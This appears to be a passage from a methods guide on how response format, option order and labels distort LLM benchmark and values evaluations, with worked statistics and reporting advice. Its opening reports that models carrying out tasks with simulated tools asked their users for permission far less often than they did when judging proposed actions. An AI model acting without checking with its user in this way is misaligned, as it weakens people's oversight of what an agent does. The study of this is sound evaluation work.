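In all five formats, the model judged an action that someone else had proposed. When Pochampally had the models carry out the same 48 tasks with simulated tools, every model asked the user less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgements but only 4.2% of its tasks. Even for Claude Opus 4.8, the steadiest model across formats, the rate fell from 23.3% to 16.3%. The cause of the drop is unclear, because the tool version also left out the proposed action and any mention of permission.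 But a claim that an agent will check with its user needs support from the tool version, however stable the judgements are across formats.

### Correcting for option order and labels

A model may favour an option because of its position in the list or because of its label. Rotating the options balances both. With four options, an evaluator can use four orders in which each option appears once in every position, instead of all 24. With two options, a single swap is enough. If the labels always run from A to D, rotation doesn't show whether the position or the letter caused the bias. To separate them, the evaluator has to move the letters independently of the positions.

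Studies reviewed in *GYROval* suggest labels are often the larger problem. Removing them considerably reduced GPT-3.5's uneven use of the options, but also lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on a commonsense test. Telling models that the order was random did not remove the bias. For the same money, rotating the order worked slightly better than repeating a single order. In one comparison, GPT-4's agreement with human judgements was 62.5% with rotation and 60.9% with repetition alone.

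The corrected average should appear beside the result for each order. Suppose model X chooses "delete" in 70% of runs whether it is listed first or second, while model Y chooses it in 90% of runs when it is first and 50% when it is second. Both have a corrected rate of 70%, but only Y's rate depends on the order. It is also useful to report the share of questions on which the model's choice changes when the options are swapped.

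*GYROval* presented answer options in a fixed order. Its developers could identify which option counted towards the score in 141 questions, and that option came second in 129 of them. A model with a slight preference for second options would therefore have appeared to hold more secular or emancipative values. The developers report that a pilot found no substantial order effect, but they kept no record of its size or the models it covered.

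Correction can also leave very little behind. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models and read the first-token probabilities of the option labels. They randomised the order of the options and, for a question with k options, measured:

A-bias = P(the model picks the option labelled A) − 1/k

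A model that ignored the labels would score zero, but every model had a substantial bias. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over the possible orders. After this, models without instruction training had an almost even spread of answers on every question, and most of the differences between models disappeared. The answers of instruction-trained models varied more between questions but were still closer to an even spread than to the census results. GPT-4 came closest to the American population, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

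An even spread after correction can come from a model that repeats one letter, as in Won and colleagues' dilemmas, rather than from doubt. The results within each order would show whether this happened. The survey also asked about matters such as sex and health insurance, on which a model has no answer of its own. These models are now old, and first-token probabilities often differ from written answers, so the finding is better evidence against uncorrected surveys than for the claim that current models have no leanings.

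### Whether forced answers exaggerate or weaken an effect

The research that *GYROval* reviews doesn't support applying a standard adjustment for forced answers when an evaluator finds a gap between formats. In one study it covers, cultural leanings grew stronger without fixed options, which implies that the options had weakened them. The Washington Post replication and Khan and colleagues' experiment suggest the opposite, that restrictive formats exaggerate leanings.

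*GYROval* also counts a study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues as evidence that forced choices deflate effects. But the study's correction only reordered the fixed options, so it can't show how forced answers differ from open ones. Whether forced choices deflate or inflate effects probably depends on the model, the subject and the alternative format, so an evaluator has to measure this each time.

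### When two models change places

Format matters most in a comparison if it affects one model more than another. In this illustrative example, two models answer the same 500 questions in three formats:

| Format | Model A | Model B | Only A correct | Only B correct | A's lead, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed options | 72% | 69% | 60 questions | 45 questions | +3 points (−1 to +7) |
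| One-sentence answer | 64% | 68% | 40 | 60 | −4 (−7.9 to −0.1) |
| Free text of any length | 61% | 66% | 45 | 70 | −5 (−9.2 to −0.8) |
| Format spread | 11 points | 3 points | | | |

Model A leads with fixed options but trails in two other formats. A leaderboard that used only fixed options would rank A first and would not show that its score drops by 11 points outside that format.

Because both models answered the same questions, the evaluator can compare them question by question. Questions that both models got right or both got wrong don't affect the difference, so the test uses only the others. If b is the number that only A got right and c the number that only B got right:

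z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

This is McNemar's test. If the models were equally good, z would fall outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. With fixed options, z is 15/√105, or about 1.5, so A's lead could easily be chance. Treating the scores as coming from different sets of questions would widen the margin of error from 4 points to 5.6.

In the other two formats z is −2.0 and −2.3, which would normally count as significant. But running three tests makes a false positive more likely. A simple correction divides the 5% significance level by three, which raises the required absolute value of z to 2.4, and neither result reaches it. The evaluator can't yet say with confidence which model is better in any one format.

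To test separately whether the format changes the comparison, the evaluator subtracts B's result from A's on each of the 500 questions in the first format, does the same in the third, and subtracts the second difference from the first. The average is 3 − (−5) = 8 points. If these per-question values have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error is 0.6/√500, or 2.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 13 points. This is strong evidence that the comparison depends on the format, even though no lead within a single format is secure.

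With several runs per question, the evaluator should average each model's results for every question before comparing models. *GYROval* has 225 questions with 30 runs each for most models. Since the answers hardly varied between runs, treating all 6,750 answers as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. A sign-flip test suits averages like these. It reverses the sign of each question's difference at random, many times, and counts how often the overall difference is at least as large as the real one. With only 12 pairs per set, Pochampally could check all 4,096 sign combinations.

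These calculations treat the questions as a sample from a larger pool. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on that pool generalized accuracy and performance on the test's own questions benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because only the uncertainty in generalized accuracy includes the effect of which questions happened to be on the test. The claim that A "knows more medicine" is about generalized accuracy.

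Detecting a small lead also takes many questions. *GYROval* cites an estimate of roughly 1,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. If the models disagreed as often as A and B did with fixed options, the number would be closer to 1,800.

### Which conclusions a gap threatens

The same gap can undermine one conclusion and leave another untouched:

| Conclusion | When a gap threatens it | Illustration |
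|---|---|---|
| An absolute level | When the format spread is larger than chance would produce | "A answers 72% correctly" holds only for fixed options |
| A ranking | When the lead changes sides, or is too small to distinguish from chance | The order of A and B depends on the format |
| A pass threshold | When the scores fall on both sides of the pass mark | At 65%, A passes once and fails twice. At 60%, it passes every time |
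| A claim about values | When the position disappears with a neutral option, an open question or a new option order | A model picks "privacy" when forced but otherwise chooses "equal" |

Model B passes the 65% mark in all three formats, but its lowest score is 66%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. So it might not pass again with new questions, even though its scores differ by only 3 points across formats.

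Rankings may stay similar when a change moves every model's score in the same direction. In *GYROval*, the average share of answers on the counted side was 0.57 when 20 models acted as agents and 0.80 when they judged someone else's behaviour. The models' rankings still agreed across roles much more than expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both value scales, but some models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places. Each role had its own questions, which may explain some of the movement. The result supports claims about which models rank at the extremes, but gives little support to claims about exact positions in the middle.

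A score is harder to overturn when it is claimed only for the format that was tested. If a hospital's software makes a model choose one of four diagnosis codes, and the evaluator tested it with the same codes in the same order, a different result in free text doesn't make the score wrong. Even a bias caused by the order of the codes belongs in the score, because the same bias will occur when the hospital uses the software. The free-text result matters once someone uses the score as evidence that the model understands the diagnoses.

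A gap between formats also doesn't show which score is more accurate. The 72% score may be accurate, with Model A losing marks in prose for badly expressed answers. Or the 61% score may be accurate, with clues in the options raising the other score. Showing the model the options without the question would help to distinguish these explanations.

### What current guidance asks evaluators to report

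Many benchmarks lack the information needed for any of these judgements. Of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity. Multiple choice was the only response format in 18.5%. The review covers papers from leading conferences up to 2024 and omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Its checklist for new benchmarks includes measuring how format constraints affect performance and checking any software that extracts the answers.

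Government bodies have begun to give similar advice. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide covering everything from defining objectives to analysing and reporting results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). *Automated Evaluation* advises evaluators to start by defining what they are measuring and to consider whether the question format reflects the intended use. It also recommends running several trials per question, reporting standard errors or intervals, keeping complete logs and recording the settings that evaluators tried and discarded.

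Its guide doesn't cover how to interpret results or how to test what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. The guide is therefore less helpful for claims about values or political leanings, which are the most sensitive to the choice of format.

A short report for model A might read, "72% with fixed options, 64% in one sentence and 61% in free text (each ±4 points); format spread 11 points; 500 questions, five runs each, option order rotated." Pochampally similarly recommends separate scores for an agent's agreement with people, response to relevant changes, format sensitivity and behaviour with tools. These measures were only weakly related across the ten models, so a combined score would hide the differences.

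### How the check itself can mislead

Rewriting a question for a new format can change its meaning. For example, "Which of these cities is furthest north?" has no fixed answer once the list is removed. In DelegationBench, the policy-style wording caused the largest shift for eight of the ten models. We can't tell from the shifts alone whether that wording exposed real instability or set a different standard for when an agent has permission.

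Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, took more care than most to avoid this problem. They turned multiple-choice questions into true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions. Four language models first judged whether each question could be converted, and at least three had to approve it. After the rewriting and further checks, people reviewed a sample and judged that 97.8% of the rewrites kept the meaning but only 91.7% kept the correct answer. If around 8% of the answers are wrong for their new questions, a gap of a few points between formats could come entirely from the rewriting.

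Liu and colleagues also counted how many questions a model solved in at least one format and how many it solved in all four. Unlike totals, these counts show whether a model solves the same questions in each format, but guessing inflates the first count. The researchers treated a format as solved if the model got at least two of three paraphrases right, which independent guesses would achieve half the time on true-or-false questions and 16% of the time with four options. A model that only guessed would therefore solve about 58% of questions in at least one format. Guessing inflates the count for all four formats much less, because guesses seldom succeed in free text.

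Coding errors can also look like an effect of format, because only the open answers need interpretation. Pochampally reports that 1,310 of 1,440 open answers could be coded. The other 130 were technical failures by one model, Qwen 3.6 27B, rather than vague answers. The harder problem was that the two language models doing the coding agreed on a usable decision for only 1,095 replies. Some replies came from models in the same family as a coder. When Pochampally used only coders from other families, most estimates of the act rate moved by less than 3 points, but GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 57.9% to 67.5%. An evaluator should have people code a sample from each format and each model, without telling them which model wrote each reply.

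Finally, running several formats lets the evaluator choose among several results. A's developer could publish only the fixed-option scores and B's developer only the free-text ones, though every number would be accurate. Choosing the highest score also exaggerates performance when the formats are equally good. If chance gives each score a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of five scores will be about 2.3 points too high on average.

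Using a different format for each model can be legitimate. The Network accepts that an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may need to adapt the prompt to that model. It advises adapting the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another set that the evaluator has not looked at. If, on the new questions, A still scored 72% with fixed options and B scored 69%, A would have the higher best score, but B could still be the better choice for users who type their questions and read the replies.
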